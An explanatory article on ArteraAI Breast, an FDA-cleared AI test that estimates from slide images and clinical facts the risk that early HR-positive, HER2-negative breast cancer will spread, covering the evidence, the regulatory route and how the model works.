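# ArteraAI Breast: the FDA-cleared AI test for the risk that early breast cancer will spread

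## What treatment decision is the test meant to inform?

ArteraAI Breast is software that estimates the risk that an early breast cancer will spread to distant organs. The company Artera makes it, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in May 2026. According to the trade news site MedTech Dive, the software combines images of tumour tissue with the patient's age, tumour size and the state of the nearby lymph nodes, then places the patient in a low-risk or high-risk group. The result is meant to help patients and doctors decide how much further treatment to add after surgery, especially whether to add chemotherapy.

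### The disease

Pathologists sort breast cancers by the proteins their cells carry. Hormone receptor-positive (HR-positive) cancers have receptors for oestrogen, progesterone or both. When oestrogen binds to its receptor, it signals the cell to grow. Some tumours make too much of another receptor protein, HER2, and those that don't are called HER2-negative.

HR-positive, HER2-negative cancers are by far the most common type of breast cancer. Li and Li (2025), in *Incidence Rate Trends of Breast Cancer Overall and by Molecular Subtype*, counted 749,790 of them among US women diagnosed from 2010 to 2019, or 73.9% of invasive cancers of known type, in registries that cover about half the population. The FDA (2026) estimates that they make up about 70% of the 321,910 new cases it expects in American women this year, or roughly 225,000 women.

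"Early-stage" means that the cancer has not spread beyond the breast and nearby lymph nodes. Doctors write N0 when they find no cancer in those nodes and N1 when they find a little, typically in one to three. The outlook at this stage is good. Mayo Clinic's *Survival rates* reports five-year relative survival, which compares patients with people who do not have breast cancer. For HR-positive, HER2-negative disease, it is 100% when the cancer is only in the breast, 91% when it has reached nearby nodes or tissue, and 38% when it has spread to distant organs.

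Five years is a short time in this disease, though, because surgery doesn't remove cells that have already spread, and in HR-positive cancer these can stay dormant for a decade or more. The best figures come from *Reductions in recurrence in women with early breast cancer entering clinical trials* (Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group [EBCTCG], 2024), which pools individual patient records from randomised trials. It includes 114,811 women with oestrogen receptor-positive cancer who were due to take hormone-blocking drugs for at least five years. Among those who joined a trial from 2000 to 2009, the cancer spread to a distant organ within ten years in 7.3% of women with no affected lymph nodes, 14.7% of women with one to three, and 28.5% of women with four to nine.

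The yearly risk in these women stayed roughly constant, whereas in oestrogen receptor-negative cancer about 80% of the risk came in the first five years. A constant yearly risk is enough to explain why so many recurrences come late, since most of a patient's remaining years come after year five. In an earlier EBCTCG analysis of women who were free of cancer at five years, even among those with a tumour of 2 cm or less and clear nodes, 13% had a distant recurrence by year twenty. Treatment has improved since, and the group thinks the long-term risk is now about a tenth lower.

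The trials did not record HER2 status for 43% of the women with oestrogen receptor-positive cancer, so these numbers include some women with HER2-positive disease. When the EBCTCG separately analysed women with documented HER2-negative cancer, the results were not materially different.

### The choices after surgery

Doctors call drug or radiation treatment after surgery adjuvant therapy. Its purpose is to destroy or hold back cells that surgery left behind.

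Nearly all patients with HR-positive cancer take endocrine therapy, usually for five years. Tamoxifen blocks the oestrogen receptor, while the aromatase inhibitors (anastrozole, letrozole and exemestane) lower oestrogen levels in the body. A risk score will seldom change this part of the plan, because the evidence for these drugs is very strong. In the trials tabulated in *Appraising Adjuvant Endocrine Therapy in Hormone Receptor Positive HER2-Negative Breast Cancer*, five years of tamoxifen cut the recurrence rate by 47% in the first five years and by 32% in the next five, after treatment had ended.

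Whether to give chemotherapy is the harder decision. The usual drugs are an anthracycline, such as doxorubicin, and a taxane, such as docetaxel, given in cycles over several months. They kill dividing cells throughout the body, including healthy ones, so doctors mostly reserve them for patients at higher risk.

A smaller group of patients takes endocrine therapy for more than five years. Guidelines cited in *The clinical usefulness of the CTS5* recommend up to ten years for women with affected nodes and a case-by-case decision for women without. The benefit is often small. The EBCTCG estimates that a woman without affected nodes who stops at five years has about a 4.5% risk of distant recurrence over the next five. Continuing would cut that risk by about a quarter, so roughly one woman in a hundred would benefit. All hundred would risk side effects, which include blood clots and endometrial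 cancer with tamoxifen, and bone loss and fractures with aromatase inhibitors.

Other patients get stronger treatment, such as abemaciclib or ribociclib. Both are CDK4/6 inhibitors, drugs that stop cells from copying their DNA and dividing. According to *Austrian treatment algorithms 2025*, the main abemaciclib trial took patients with at least four affected nodes, or one to three plus another high-risk feature. Adding the drug to endocrine therapy raised the share of patients alive and free of invasive cancer at seven years by 6.5 percentage points. Adding ribociclib raised it by 4.5 points at five years, in a trial that also admitted some patients with no affected nodes. One way for those patients to qualify was a high result on a gene-based risk test. In its round-up of the 2026 ESMO cancer congress, the oncology news site OncLive (2026) reports that six-year results now show a lower death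 rate with ribociclib as well.

The newest option is giredestrant, a tablet that blocks and breaks down the oestrogen receptor. The FDA approved it on 23 November 2026 for patients at "intermediate to high risk of recurrence". So an estimate of risk can matter for several decisions, but most of the argument about risk tests is about chemotherapy.

### What a wrong answer costs

A test that rates a patient's risk too high can lead to chemotherapy that does considerable harm for little or no gain. *Anthracycline-containing and taxane-containing chemotherapy for early-stage operable breast cancer* (EBCTCG, 2023) reports side effects from two trials that compared docetaxel and cyclophosphamide with the same drugs plus an anthracycline. In both groups, about half of the women had at least one severe side effect. About a quarter had a severe shortage of the white blood cells that fight bacteria,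 and around 7% developed sepsis as a result. A similar share had moderate or worse nerve damage. Across the wider set of trials, adding an anthracycline caused about one extra case of acute myeloid leukaemia for every 700 women treated. Anthracyclines also raise the long-term risk of heart disease.

The EBCTCG concludes from its successive analyses that chemotherapy with an anthracycline and a taxane can cut deaths from breast cancer by about 40% over the first decade, compared with no chemotherapy. Average absolute benefits are available only for older regimens. *Current treatment of early breast cancer* cites trials in which anthracycline-based chemotherapy, compared with none, reduced recurrences over ten years by 8 percentage points, deaths from breast cancer by 6.5 points and deaths from any cause by 5 points. Those trials included every type of early breast cancer, and many of the cancers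 were riskier than the N0 cancers doctors see today, so these averages overstate the benefit a low-risk patient can expect.

If a patient has a 3% chance of dying of breast cancer within ten years on endocrine therapy alone, a 40% reduction from chemotherapy lowers that chance by 1.2 percentage points. About 83 such patients would need chemotherapy to prevent one death from the disease, and based on the trial figures, about 40 of them would have a severe side effect. For patients with a 15% risk, the same 40% reduction lowers it by 6 points, so about 17 would need chemotherapy to prevent one death.

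If the test rates the risk too low, the patient may skip chemotherapy that might have stopped the cancer from coming back in the bones, liver or lungs. Doctors can treat metastatic breast cancer, often for years, but they can rarely cure it. The 38% survival figure above gives a rough idea of how serious this is, though it describes people whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis. For any one patient, a missed metastasis is much worse than needless chemotherapy. But needless chemotherapy can happen to far more people, because most patients with clear nodes never have a distant recurrence.

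### What doctors go by now

Doctors start from facts they already have: the patient's age and general health, the size of the tumour, the number of affected nodes, and the grade, which is a pathologist's judgement of how abnormal the cells look under a microscope. These are cheap and informative, but *Integration of Clinical Variables for the Prediction of Late Distant Recurrence* notes that while nodal status remains a powerful guide after five years, size and especially grade become weaker. A gene-expression test adds information about the tumour's biology. A laboratory measures how active a chosen set of genes is in a piece of the tumour and turns the measurements into a score or a risk group. Oncotype DX, MammaPrint and Prosigna are the best-known examples. Oncotype DX uses 21 genes and reports a Recurrence Score from 0 to 100, which its developers designed to predict both the course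 of the disease and the benefit of chemotherapy. In *Ten-year clinical outcomes in N0 ER+ breast cancer patients*, the ten-year risk of distant recurrence on endocrine therapy alone was 2.7% for scores of 0 to 10 and 5.7% for scores of 11 to 25. Artera wants to address the drawbacks of gene-expression tests, which are their cost, the time they take, and the fact that some clinics cannot get them.

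### Prognostic and predictive

The Recurrence Score has two aims, prognosis and prediction, and much of the dispute over risk tests comes from confusing them. A test is prognostic if the groups it identifies have different outcomes, and predictive if a particular treatment works better in one of those groups than in another.

Two invented tests make the difference plain. Each divides patients into low and high risk, and within each group half of the patients get chemotherapy by lot. The figures are ten-year risks of distant metastasis. The first test is prognostic but not predictive:

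| Test A | Without chemotherapy | With chemotherapy | Proportional cut | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 4% | 3% | one quarter | 1 |
| High risk | 20% | 15% | one quarter | 5 |

High-risk patients do much worse, so the test forecasts well. But chemotherapy removes a quarter of the risk in both groups, and the result therefore carries no information about how well the drugs will work. The second test is both prognostic and predictive:

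| Test B | Without chemotherapy | With chemotherapy | Proportional cut | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 4% | 4% | none | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 12% | two fifths | 8 |

In early breast cancer, low-risk patients don't benefit from chemotherapy but still have its side effects, so a doctor who trusts the test can justifiably leave it out.

Test A is still useful. Chemotherapy lowers risk by five points for high-risk patients and one point for low-risk patients, because the high-risk patients started with more risk, and many people would decline chemotherapy for a one-point benefit. However, this reasoning takes the one-quarter reduction in risk from trials and assumes that it applies to the patient in question. Test B doesn't require that assumption, because its evidence comes from treated and untreated patients within each risk group.

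The EBCTCG has found that the proportional benefit of chemotherapy is similar whatever the patient's age and the tumour's size, grade, nodal status or receptor type, which is the pattern of Test A. But most of its trials predate routine gene-expression testing, so it had no such results to analyse. In AACR's *A Multimodal AI Model May Improve Recurrence Risk Stratification*, Joseph Sparano, an oncologist at Mount Sinai in New York, describes Oncotype DX as both prognostic for distant recurrence and predictive of chemotherapy benefit, which is the pattern of Test B. A new test needs separate evidence that it is prognostic and that it is predictive.

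### The measures

Studies of these tests report their results in a few standard measures.

The 2.7% and 5.7% above are *Kaplan–Meier estimates* of the share of patients who have had an event, such as a distant metastasis, by a given time. Statisticians calculate this share from the proportion of patients still free of the event. Each time an event occurs, they multiply that proportion by the fraction of patients under observation who did not have the event at that time. Patients whose follow-up stops early are *censored*, meaning they count until their last visit and then leave the calculation. This assumes that their later risk matches that of the patients who remain.

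A *hazard ratio* compares the rate of events in two groups over the whole follow-up, and a value of 1 means no difference. *FDA Approves Giredestrant for ER+/HER2–, Stage I-III Breast Cancer* (Wahner, 2026) reports a hazard ratio of 0.70 in the trial behind giredestrant's approval, so patients on the new drug had recurrences or died at 70% of the rate of patients on standard endocrine therapy. At three years, 92.4% of patients on giredestrant were alive and free of invasive cancer, compared with 89.6% on standard therapy, an absolute difference of only 2.8 percentage points.

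A *95% confidence interval* is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. For giredestrant, the interval was 0.57 to 0.87, entirely below 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Small numbers give wide intervals, such as the 1.1% to 6.5% range around the 2.7% risk for the lowest Recurrence Scores.

The *C-index* measures how well a test ranks patients. It is the share of pairs in which the patient who had the event sooner also had the higher score, counting only pairs where it is known who had the event sooner. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. *Multimodal Deep Learning with Routine Clinical Data for Recurrence Risk Stratification* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing tools for this disease stay below 0.7. The C-index measures only ranking, so a test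 can rank patients well and still overestimate everyone's risk.

An *interaction test* checks whether a treatment's effect differs between two groups by more than chance would readily produce, and it is the usual evidence that a test is predictive. *The advance of adjuvant treatment for triple-negative breast cancer* gives an example from two trials of an older chemotherapy regimen. The hazard ratio for chemotherapy was 0.90 (confidence interval 0.74 to 1.11) in oestrogen receptor-positive cancer and 0.46 in triple-negative cancer, which lacks both hormone receptors and excess HER2. The interaction test gave a p-value of 0.009, meaning that if chemotherapy worked equally well in both types, a difference at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time. Finding a statistically significant benefit in only one group is not enough, because the other group may have had too few events to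 show one.

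## What did the FDA clear, and on what grounds?

The FDA cleared ArteraAI Breast as a prognostic test. The agency received the application on 19 December 2025 and made its decision on 4 May 2026, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. Artera announced the clearance on 6 May.

In its letter to Artera, the FDA (2026) found the software "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, Artera's own prostate cancer software, ArteraAI Prostate. That finding allowed Artera to sell the breast cancer test.

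### The indication

Every cleared device has an indication for use, which states what the device does, for which patients and for what purpose. Doctors may use the device in other ways if they judge it appropriate, but the company may not promote it for those uses. The indication for ArteraAI Breast is short, and most of its phrases exclude some patients.

The software works on tissue from a breast resection, an operation to remove the tumour. The laboratory must have prepared the tissue in the usual way, by preserving it in formalin, embedding it in paraffin wax and staining it with haematoxylin and eosin (H and E), dyes that make cells visible on a pathology slide. The tissue must also be "treatment-naive", which excludes patients who had drug treatment to shrink the tumour before surgery, because the drugs can change how the tissue looks. The laboratory must then scan the slides on a machine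 that Artera has validated with the software. At clearance, the validated machines were the Philips Ultra Fast Scanner and the Leica Aperio GT450 DX, and the FDA agreed in advance to a plan for adding others.

The FDA cleared the test for adults with HR-positive, HER2-negative invasive breast cancer at stage N0 or N1, with no sign of distant metastasis, who have had surgery and are candidates for standard adjuvant therapy. The stage limit excludes people with four or more affected nodes, whose risk is high enough that few doctors would need a score before recommending strong treatment. The FDA set no limit by sex or menopausal status.

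A physician enters the patient's age, tumour size and nodal status. The software returns a risk score and the risks of distant metastasis at five and ten years, which are meant to "assist physicians with prognostic risk-based decisions along with other clinicopathological factors". The indication does not include predicting benefit from chemotherapy.

ArteraAI Breast is available only on prescription. In its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the FDA lists four warnings:

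- Doctors should use the software together with a complete standard evaluation of the patient.
- Only trained physicians should use the report, and only after the pathology laboratory has released it.
- A correct result depends on good slide images and proper use of the scanner.
- The laboratory must be able to trace each scan to the right patient through an anonymised identifier.

A pathologist must have diagnosed the cancer before anybody runs the software. Afterwards, a pathologist confirms that the uploaded image contains cancer, reviews the report and releases it to the doctor who requested it.

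The FDA cleared the software only for tissue removed during surgery, which does not match the announcement's phrase "at the point of diagnosis" (Artera, 2026). Doctors usually diagnose breast cancer from a needle biopsy, days or weeks before the operation. A patient deciding whether to have chemotherapy before surgery therefore has no specimen that the clearance covers. The model may well work on biopsy slides, since Artera's development data included some from a trial called ADAPT, but the clinical study behind the clearance used surgical specimens.

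### 510(k) and De Novo

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as ordinary microscopes, only have to follow general rules on matters like labelling and registration. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements the FDA writes for one type of device. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, for which the maker must show, independently of any other product, that the device is safe and effective.

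A new type of device starts in class III, however harmless it is. According to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Immunology and Microbiology Devices; Classification of Gene Expression Profiling Test* (2007), any device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976, when Congress amended the law, goes into class III automatically. It stays there until the FDA either reclassifies it or finds it equivalent to a device that does not need premarket approval.

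Most makers take the equivalence route, known as 510(k) after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It works as follows:

1. The maker chooses a predicate, a device already legally on the market that did not need premarket approval.
2. The FDA checks that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate.
3. The FDA compares the technology. If it differs, the new device can still pass, as long as the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the data show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.
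4. If the device passes, it joins the predicate's class and the maker may sell it.

The FDA tells consumers that "substantially equivalent" means "as safe and effective". The general rules for pathology devices, which Lexaris reproduces in *21 CFR Part 864*, require a maker to state why its product is equivalent, not just that it fits the written description of a class.

A device with nothing comparable on the market can't use this route. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can instead file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to put the device in class I or II based on its actual risks. If the FDA agrees, it issues an order that defines a new type of device and, for class II, sets out the special controls. The first device can then serve as the predicate for later ones.

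MammaPrint, the gene-expression test, went through an older version of this procedure, in which the maker first had to submit a 510(k) and have it rejected. On 19 January 2007 the FDA ruled that MammaPrint was not equivalent to any suitable device and placed it in class III. Its maker, Agendia, responded with a petition dated 22 January, and the FDA moved the test to class II on 6 February. Since 2012, a company that knows its device has no predicate has been able to make a De Novo request without first filing a 510(k).

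### The prostate test as predicate

Artera did that with its prostate software. The FDA received the request in November 2024 and granted it on 31 July 2025, creating a type of class II device called "software algorithm device analyzing digital images for cancer prognosis" under regulation 21 CFR 864.3755 (FDA, 2025). The definition covers prescription software that analyses digital images to estimate the prognosis of patients diagnosed with cancer, and it does not name an organ. Artera could start selling the prostate software immediately, although the online code of regulations (eCFR, *Pathology Instrumentation and Accessories*) still had no entry for 864.3755 on 12 August 2026.

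Until the breast decision, it was unclear how broadly the new device type would apply. On 28 April 2026, the consultancy Innolitics noted in *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) that no cleared device had yet used ArteraAI Prostate as a predicate, and left open whether software for other cancers would need new De Novo requests. Six days later, the FDA cleared the breast software under the same regulation as the prostate software. The agency's *Product Classification* database lists the breast version under its own product code, a label the FDA uses to group similar devices.

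The two products compare as follows:

| | ArteraAI Breast | ArteraAI Prostate |
|---|---|---|
| Route | 510(k), May 2026 | De Novo, July 2025 |
| Patients | Adults with HR-positive, HER2-negative, N0 or N1 breast cancer, after surgery | Men aged 55 or over with non-metastatic prostate cancer, before treatment |
| Specimen | Surgical resection | Needle biopsy |
| Inputs to the score | Slide images, age, tumour size, nodal status | Slide images only |
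| Risks reported | Distant metastasis at 5 and 10 years | Distant metastasis and death from prostate cancer at 10 years |
| Risk groups | Low, high | Low, intermediate, high |
| Main clinical study | 1,271 patients at three US sites | 886 patients at three US sites |

The FDA's comparison of the two tests lists three differences: the type of cancer, the specimen and the number of risk groups. It lists the use of clinical data as a similarity, but the tests use those data differently. ArteraAI Breast uses age, tumour size and nodal status to calculate the score. With the prostate test, a laboratory can enter a patient's clinical data, but the software only prints them on the report, according to the FDA's summary of that decision.

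That makes the breast results harder to interpret. A model given only nodal status would already separate patients by risk to some extent, so a good result for ArteraAI Breast reflects the images and the clinical facts together. Further analysis is needed to find out how much the images add.

### What equivalence between two cancers can mean

Breast and prostate cancers look different under the microscope, spread at different rates and respond to different drugs, so software that forecasts well in one could forecast badly in the other. The FDA's decision therefore makes sense only if equivalence does not mean that the prostate study showed the breast software to work.

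Artera chose as its predicate a product that applies the same method to another cancer. It did not use MammaPrint, which also estimates the risk that a breast cancer will spread, because the FDA defined MammaPrint's class as devices that measure RNA, the molecule that cells copy from active genes. ArteraAI Breast measures no RNA.

The breast and prostate products perform the same task by the same method, and can cause harm in the same ways. Each turns slide images into an estimate of risk, which a doctor then weighs with other information. In the De Novo order, the FDA identified two risks to health: the software may give a wrong result or none at all, and the user may misinterpret the result. Both risks apply just as much to breast cancer. The FDA set special controls to address them, and any device that enters the class must meet those controls.

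Some of the controls concern the label, which must include:

- the inputs, the type of specimen, the outputs and what a reader needs to interpret them
- the intended users and any training they need
- a statement that users should also carry out a complete standard evaluation
- the situations in which the device may fail or perform less well, including any limitations in the data behind it
- a statement that only the intended users should interpret the results.

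The others concern the evidence. The maker must provide:

- a description of the data it used to train, tune and test the algorithm, with training cases that reflect the range of conditions in real use
- data on precision and reproducibility, including results for difficult cases
- clinical data from patients who represent the intended users of the test, independent of the data used in development, with an analysis of relevant subgroups.

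A prostate test determined what Artera had to prove. The comparison is reasonable because Artera also had to provide independent clinical data from patients representative of those the new test is intended for, people with breast cancer. Artera developed the model and set its cut-off with data from six clinical trials. It then tested the finished software on 1,271 patients from three US sites. The FDA's summary includes separate results by race and by treatment.

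A 510(k) for software in this class must include clinical data. The FDA doesn't require this of every 510(k). In *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, it describes the standard as comparative and says that a submission may include clinical data "as appropriate".

The controls do not require Artera to show that doctors make better treatment decisions with the score, or that patients live longer. They also do not require a comparison with gene-expression tests, or with a forecast from age, tumour size and nodal status alone. In a neighbouring class, for software that helps pathologists reach a diagnosis, the FDA requires the maker to test how well pathologists perform with and without the software, but the prognosis class has no equivalent rule.

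The FDA looked at whether outcomes differed between the risk groups. In the prostate study, the ten-year risk of distant metastasis was 28.1% in the high-risk group and 3.3% in the low-risk group, compared with 8.1% in all patients. The agency judged both differences from the overall figure to be statistically and clinically significant. It made the same comparison for the breast software and reached the same conclusion. This is a fair check that a test is prognostic, but it is easy to pass for a test that already includes two strong clinical predictors.

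The FDA also published less of its reasoning for the breast test than for the prostate test. In the prostate summary, it wrote that the software might reduce both undertreatment and overtreatment, that false results could lead to poor care, and that doctors were unlikely to rely on the score alone. It concluded that the probable benefits outweighed the probable risks. The breast summary has no such assessment and ends with a single sentence in support of equivalence. Much of the prostate reasoning probably carries over, but the consequences of a wrong result differ between the two diseases.

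### Why "cleared" is not "approved"

The FDA clears a 510(k) device when it finds the device equivalent to one already on sale. For devices, "approved" refers to premarket approval, the route for class III, though people often use the word for anything the FDA allows on the market. Giredestrant, as a new drug, also needed the FDA's approval.

Under 21 CFR 807.97, which the FDA cites in its letter to Artera, a company misbrands a device if it suggests that going through the 510(k) process amounts to official approval. *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022), by the law firm Goodwin, warns device makers about the consequences of using the wrong term. The FDA asks different questions when it clears a device and when it approves one, and a cleared device is not necessarily less accurate than an approved one.

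Artera uses "cleared" throughout its announcement, which is strictly correct for the breast software but not for the prostate software, for which the FDA granted a De Novo request. The FDA has also used the word loosely. Its consumer notice *Test Determines Risk of Breast Cancer Returning* described MammaPrint as "cleared" in February 2007, although that decision was also a De Novo classification.

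In the announcement, Artera's chief executive, Andre Esteva, refers to the company's "FDA-cleared AI platform", which is more misleading. The FDA has authorised two products, each for a stated use, and has not cleared a platform for cancer in general. The breast algorithm is locked, so it does not keep learning from new patients. Artera would need a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, except changes made under the scanner plan.

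### Is it the first?

Artera calls ArteraAI Breast the "first and only" FDA-cleared tool that uses digital pathology to sort breast cancer patients by risk. A count by the consultancy Innolitics supports this. As of 28 April 2026, it had found 51 authorised devices that use AI in pathology and related fields, of which only seven analyse whole slide images, the high-resolution scans of tissue slides. The seven include ArteraAI Prostate and two devices that help pathologists detect prostate cancer, Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read.

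The remaining four date from 2004 to 2009 and score stained tissue. At least two of them measure HER2, so software for breast cancer slides is not new. But those systems help a pathologist measure a protein and do not estimate whether the cancer will spread. Innolitics' count depends on how it labelled each record, though a cleared risk test for breast cancer slides would have been hard to miss among seven devices.

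The claim depends on the words "digital pathology". The FDA has allowed gene-expression tests for the same purpose since 2007, starting with MammaPrint. The FDA originally limited that test to patients under 61 with stage I or II disease, a tumour of 5 cm or less and no affected lymph nodes. The test needed fresh frozen tissue, and a single laboratory performed it. Doctors were to use the result "as a prognostic marker only".

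A later version, the MammaPrint sequencing kit, has no age limit and works on tissue in paraffin wax, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. Other clinical laboratories can run it. Much like ArteraAI Breast, it estimates the risk of distant metastasis within five years and up to ten, but still only for patients whose lymph nodes are free of cancer. The FDA also states that the kit is not for inferring an individual patient's likely response to treatment. None of the four warnings in the ArteraAI Breast summary is that explicit, though the FDA refers readers to the product's label for the complete list.

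The FDA cleared Prosigna next, on 6 September 2013, in the class it had created for MammaPrint, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* record. CAP Today reported that the test estimates the chance of living ten years without a distant recurrence, in postmenopausal women with HR-positive cancer who have had surgery. It covers women with clear nodes and, according to Innolitics' copy of the FDA's text, those with one to three affected nodes who will have endocrine therapy alone. Oncotype DX is missing from this history because its maker runs it in its own laboratory, and US companies can sell such tests without FDA clearance.

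Of the three cleared tests, only ArteraAI Breast has an indication that includes premenopausal women with affected lymph nodes. The evidence may not be equally strong for everyone this indication covers, since 207 of the 1,271 patients in the breast study had N1 disease and 201 were under 50.

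## How does the software turn a slide into a risk score?

ArteraAI Breast needs no extra tissue because it uses slides that a pathology laboratory already makes after a breast cancer operation. The software turns the slide images into numbers that describe the tissue, then combines them with clinical facts to calculate a single score. The FDA has published a detailed description of the laboratory's part of this process, but only an outline of the calculation.

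### From tissue block to report

Suppose a surgeon has removed a 1.8 cm tumour and a few cancer-free lymph nodes from a 58-year-old woman. The laboratory preserves the tumour and embeds it in wax as usual. A technician cuts slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, mounts them on glass and applies the H and E stain, which colours the cell nuclei blue or purple and most of the rest pink. A pathologist examines the slides, confirms the diagnosis and grades the cancer.

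All of this would happen without the software. The FDA's decision summary describes the steps that follow:

1. The laboratory scans the slides at 40x magnification. Each pixel covers about 0.25 micrometres, so one square centimetre of tissue becomes an image of about 1.6 billion pixels.
2. Staff check that each image is sharp, free of defects and shows all the tissue on the slide.
3. The laboratory uploads the images to Artera's web portal, with an anonymised identifier and the patient's age, tumour size and nodal status.
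4. Artera's system converts images from the Philips scanner, which uses its own file format, into a standard one. Images from the Leica scanner don't need converting.
5. The software calculates the score and puts the result in a PDF report.
6. The pathologist approves the report and releases it to the doctor.

CLP's *FDA Clears AI Breast Cancer Risk Stratification Tool* describes the results as available the same day.

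The laboratory uploads every slide that shows the highest grade the pathologist found in the tumour, and no others. If three of a woman's slides show grade 2 cancer and two show only grade 1, the laboratory uploads the three grade 2 slides. Grade therefore determines which tissue the software analyses, although it is not an input to the score. Two pathologists who disagree about the grade could send different slides and get different scores.

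The FDA does not explain how the software handles several slides from one patient. It describes a single raw score per patient, but also says the report gives the "highest" risk category, which suggests that one patient's slides can produce more than one category. If so, a patient with more slides has more chances of a high-risk result. Patients needed only one suitable slide to enter the clinical study, so hospitals that routinely upload several could get a larger share of high-risk results than there was in the study.

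### From pixels to features

A computer can't easily learn to predict metastasis from raw pixels. Each patient supplies billions of pixels but only one outcome, and in most patients the cancer did not spread. A model could therefore find chance patterns that fit its training patients but don't hold for other patients.

Developers get around this by training two models. The first learns to describe tissue without being given any outcomes, which is called self-supervised learning. The second, which is much smaller, learns to relate those descriptions to what happened to the patients. The FDA confirms that ArteraAI Breast uses self-supervised learning to extract image features. The best worked example is an earlier prostate cancer model from the same company, which *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning* (Esteva, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes step by step.

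The team began with 16,204 slides from 5,654 men in five clinical trials. They combined all of each man's tissue into one large image and cut it into patches of 256 by 256 pixels, each roughly an eighth of a millimetre across at the 20x magnification they used. A small neural network then discarded patches that showed only blank glass or defects. The team had trained it on 3,366 hand-labelled patches, and it sorted 97.6% of the remaining hand-labelled patches correctly.

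A larger network learned to describe the patches by being trained to detect whether two altered copies came from the same original patch. Typical alterations include cropping, flipping and changing the colours. To match the copies, the network must rely on features that stay the same, such as the shape and arrangement of the cells. Nobody has to label the patches, because the origin of each copy is already known.

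After training, the network turned each patch into a list of 128 numbers, called features. Patches that look alike get similar lists. To find out what the features captured, the researchers sorted about 10 million patches into 25 clusters and asked a pathologist to describe the 20 most typical patches in each. The descriptions can link the features to tissue patterns that a pathologist recognises, but they cannot explain why a particular man gets a high score. Esteva and colleagues left that question to later work.

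### From thousands of patches to one patient

A patient may have thousands of patches, each with its own list of features. To give the patient one score, the model has to combine these lists into a single summary, a step called pooling. The prostate model averaged the lists.

Averaging has an obvious weakness. If a small area of aggressive cancer lies in a large area of harmless-looking tissue, the average will hardly reflect it. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed a weighted average in which the model learns how much each patch should count:

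z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Here n is the number of patches, h₁ is the list of features for the first patch, a₁ is its weight, and z is the summary for the whole patient. The weights always add up to 1, so a patient with more tissue does not get a larger total. The order of the patches makes no difference either. Each weight comes from the features of the patch:

aₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)), where sₖ = wᵀ tanh(Vhₖ)

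The second expression gives patch k a relevance score, sₖ. Training adjusts the numbers in V, a table, and w, a list. The function tanh squeezes values to between −1 and 1. The first expression converts the relevance scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If every patch has the same relevance score, each weight is 1/n and the formula gives a plain average.

For example, three patches might have values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for a single feature. Their plain average is 0.4. If the model gives the patches relevance scores of 0, 0 and 2, their weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, and the weighted average is 0.74, which is much closer to the third patch's value.

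Ilse and colleagues found that this method beat other ways of pooling on two sets of tissue images, one from breast cancer and one from colon cancer. Researchers now often use it on breast slides. For example, Kaczmarzyk, Van Alsten and colleagues combined it with 12 different feature-extracting models to estimate the result of a gene-expression test from the slide alone (*Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer*). A developer can also display the weights as a map of the areas that counted most, but a pathologist still has to work out what is unusual about the tissue there.

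### Adding the clinical facts

The prostate model combined each man's 128 averaged features with six clinical variables, including his age, tumour grade and level of PSA, a protein measured in the blood. A program called CatBoost then turned these 134 numbers into a risk score. CatBoost builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by the trees before it.

A poster by Artera reports how much each kind of input contributed, measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which has the same scale as the C-index. For distant metastasis within five years, the standard clinical risk groups had an AUC of 0.735, and the images alone had 0.779. Adding all six clinical variables to the images raised the AUC to 0.837. The researchers deliberately picked a test set in which the clinical risk groups would score between 0.70 and 0.75, to match earlier studies, so the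 0.735 is partly a result of how they chose the patients.

Training a model on outcomes must also account for censored patients, whose follow-up stopped early. Survival models are usually trained by comparing, for each metastasis, the score of the patient whose cancer spread with the scores of everyone still under observation at that point. Training adjusts the model so that the patient whose cancer spread tends to have the higher score. These comparisons include a censored patient only up to her last visit.

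### What Artera has not disclosed

The public documents don't show that the breast software is the prostate model with different slides. Even the prostate software that the FDA authorised in 2025 differs from the prostate model published in 2022, because it calculates its score from images alone.

For the breast software, the FDA describes an "AI Engine" made of several "building block models", which calculates a score from self-supervised image features and three clinical variables. The FDA does not give the patch size, network type, number of features or pooling method. It also doesn't specify how the software combines the images with the clinical variables, or how training dealt with incomplete follow-up. Artera's *Rethink What's Possible in Breast Cancer Testing*, which describes a separate version of the test that Artera runs in its own laboratory, is no more specific. It refers to "a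 unique algorithm" that assesses the images and the clinical data together.

Companies commonly keep such details secret, and a doctor can judge a test by its results without knowing them. But outside researchers can't rebuild the model or look inside it for hidden weaknesses, such as scores that vary with how a laboratory stains its slides, so they have to rely on studies of its output.

Kates-Harbeck, Kreipe and colleagues, in *Multimodal artificial intelligence models from baseline histopathology to predict prognosis*, tested an early research version on patients from two German trials, PlanB and ADAPT. They used 60% of the 5,259 patients to develop the model and the other 40% to test it. In the test patients, the rate of distant recurrence rose 2.3-fold for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of the full score. The image component alone was also associated with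 recurrence, with a 1.6-fold rise per standard deviation (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.9). That rise was about 1.5-fold both in patients with grade 2 tumours and in those with grade 3.

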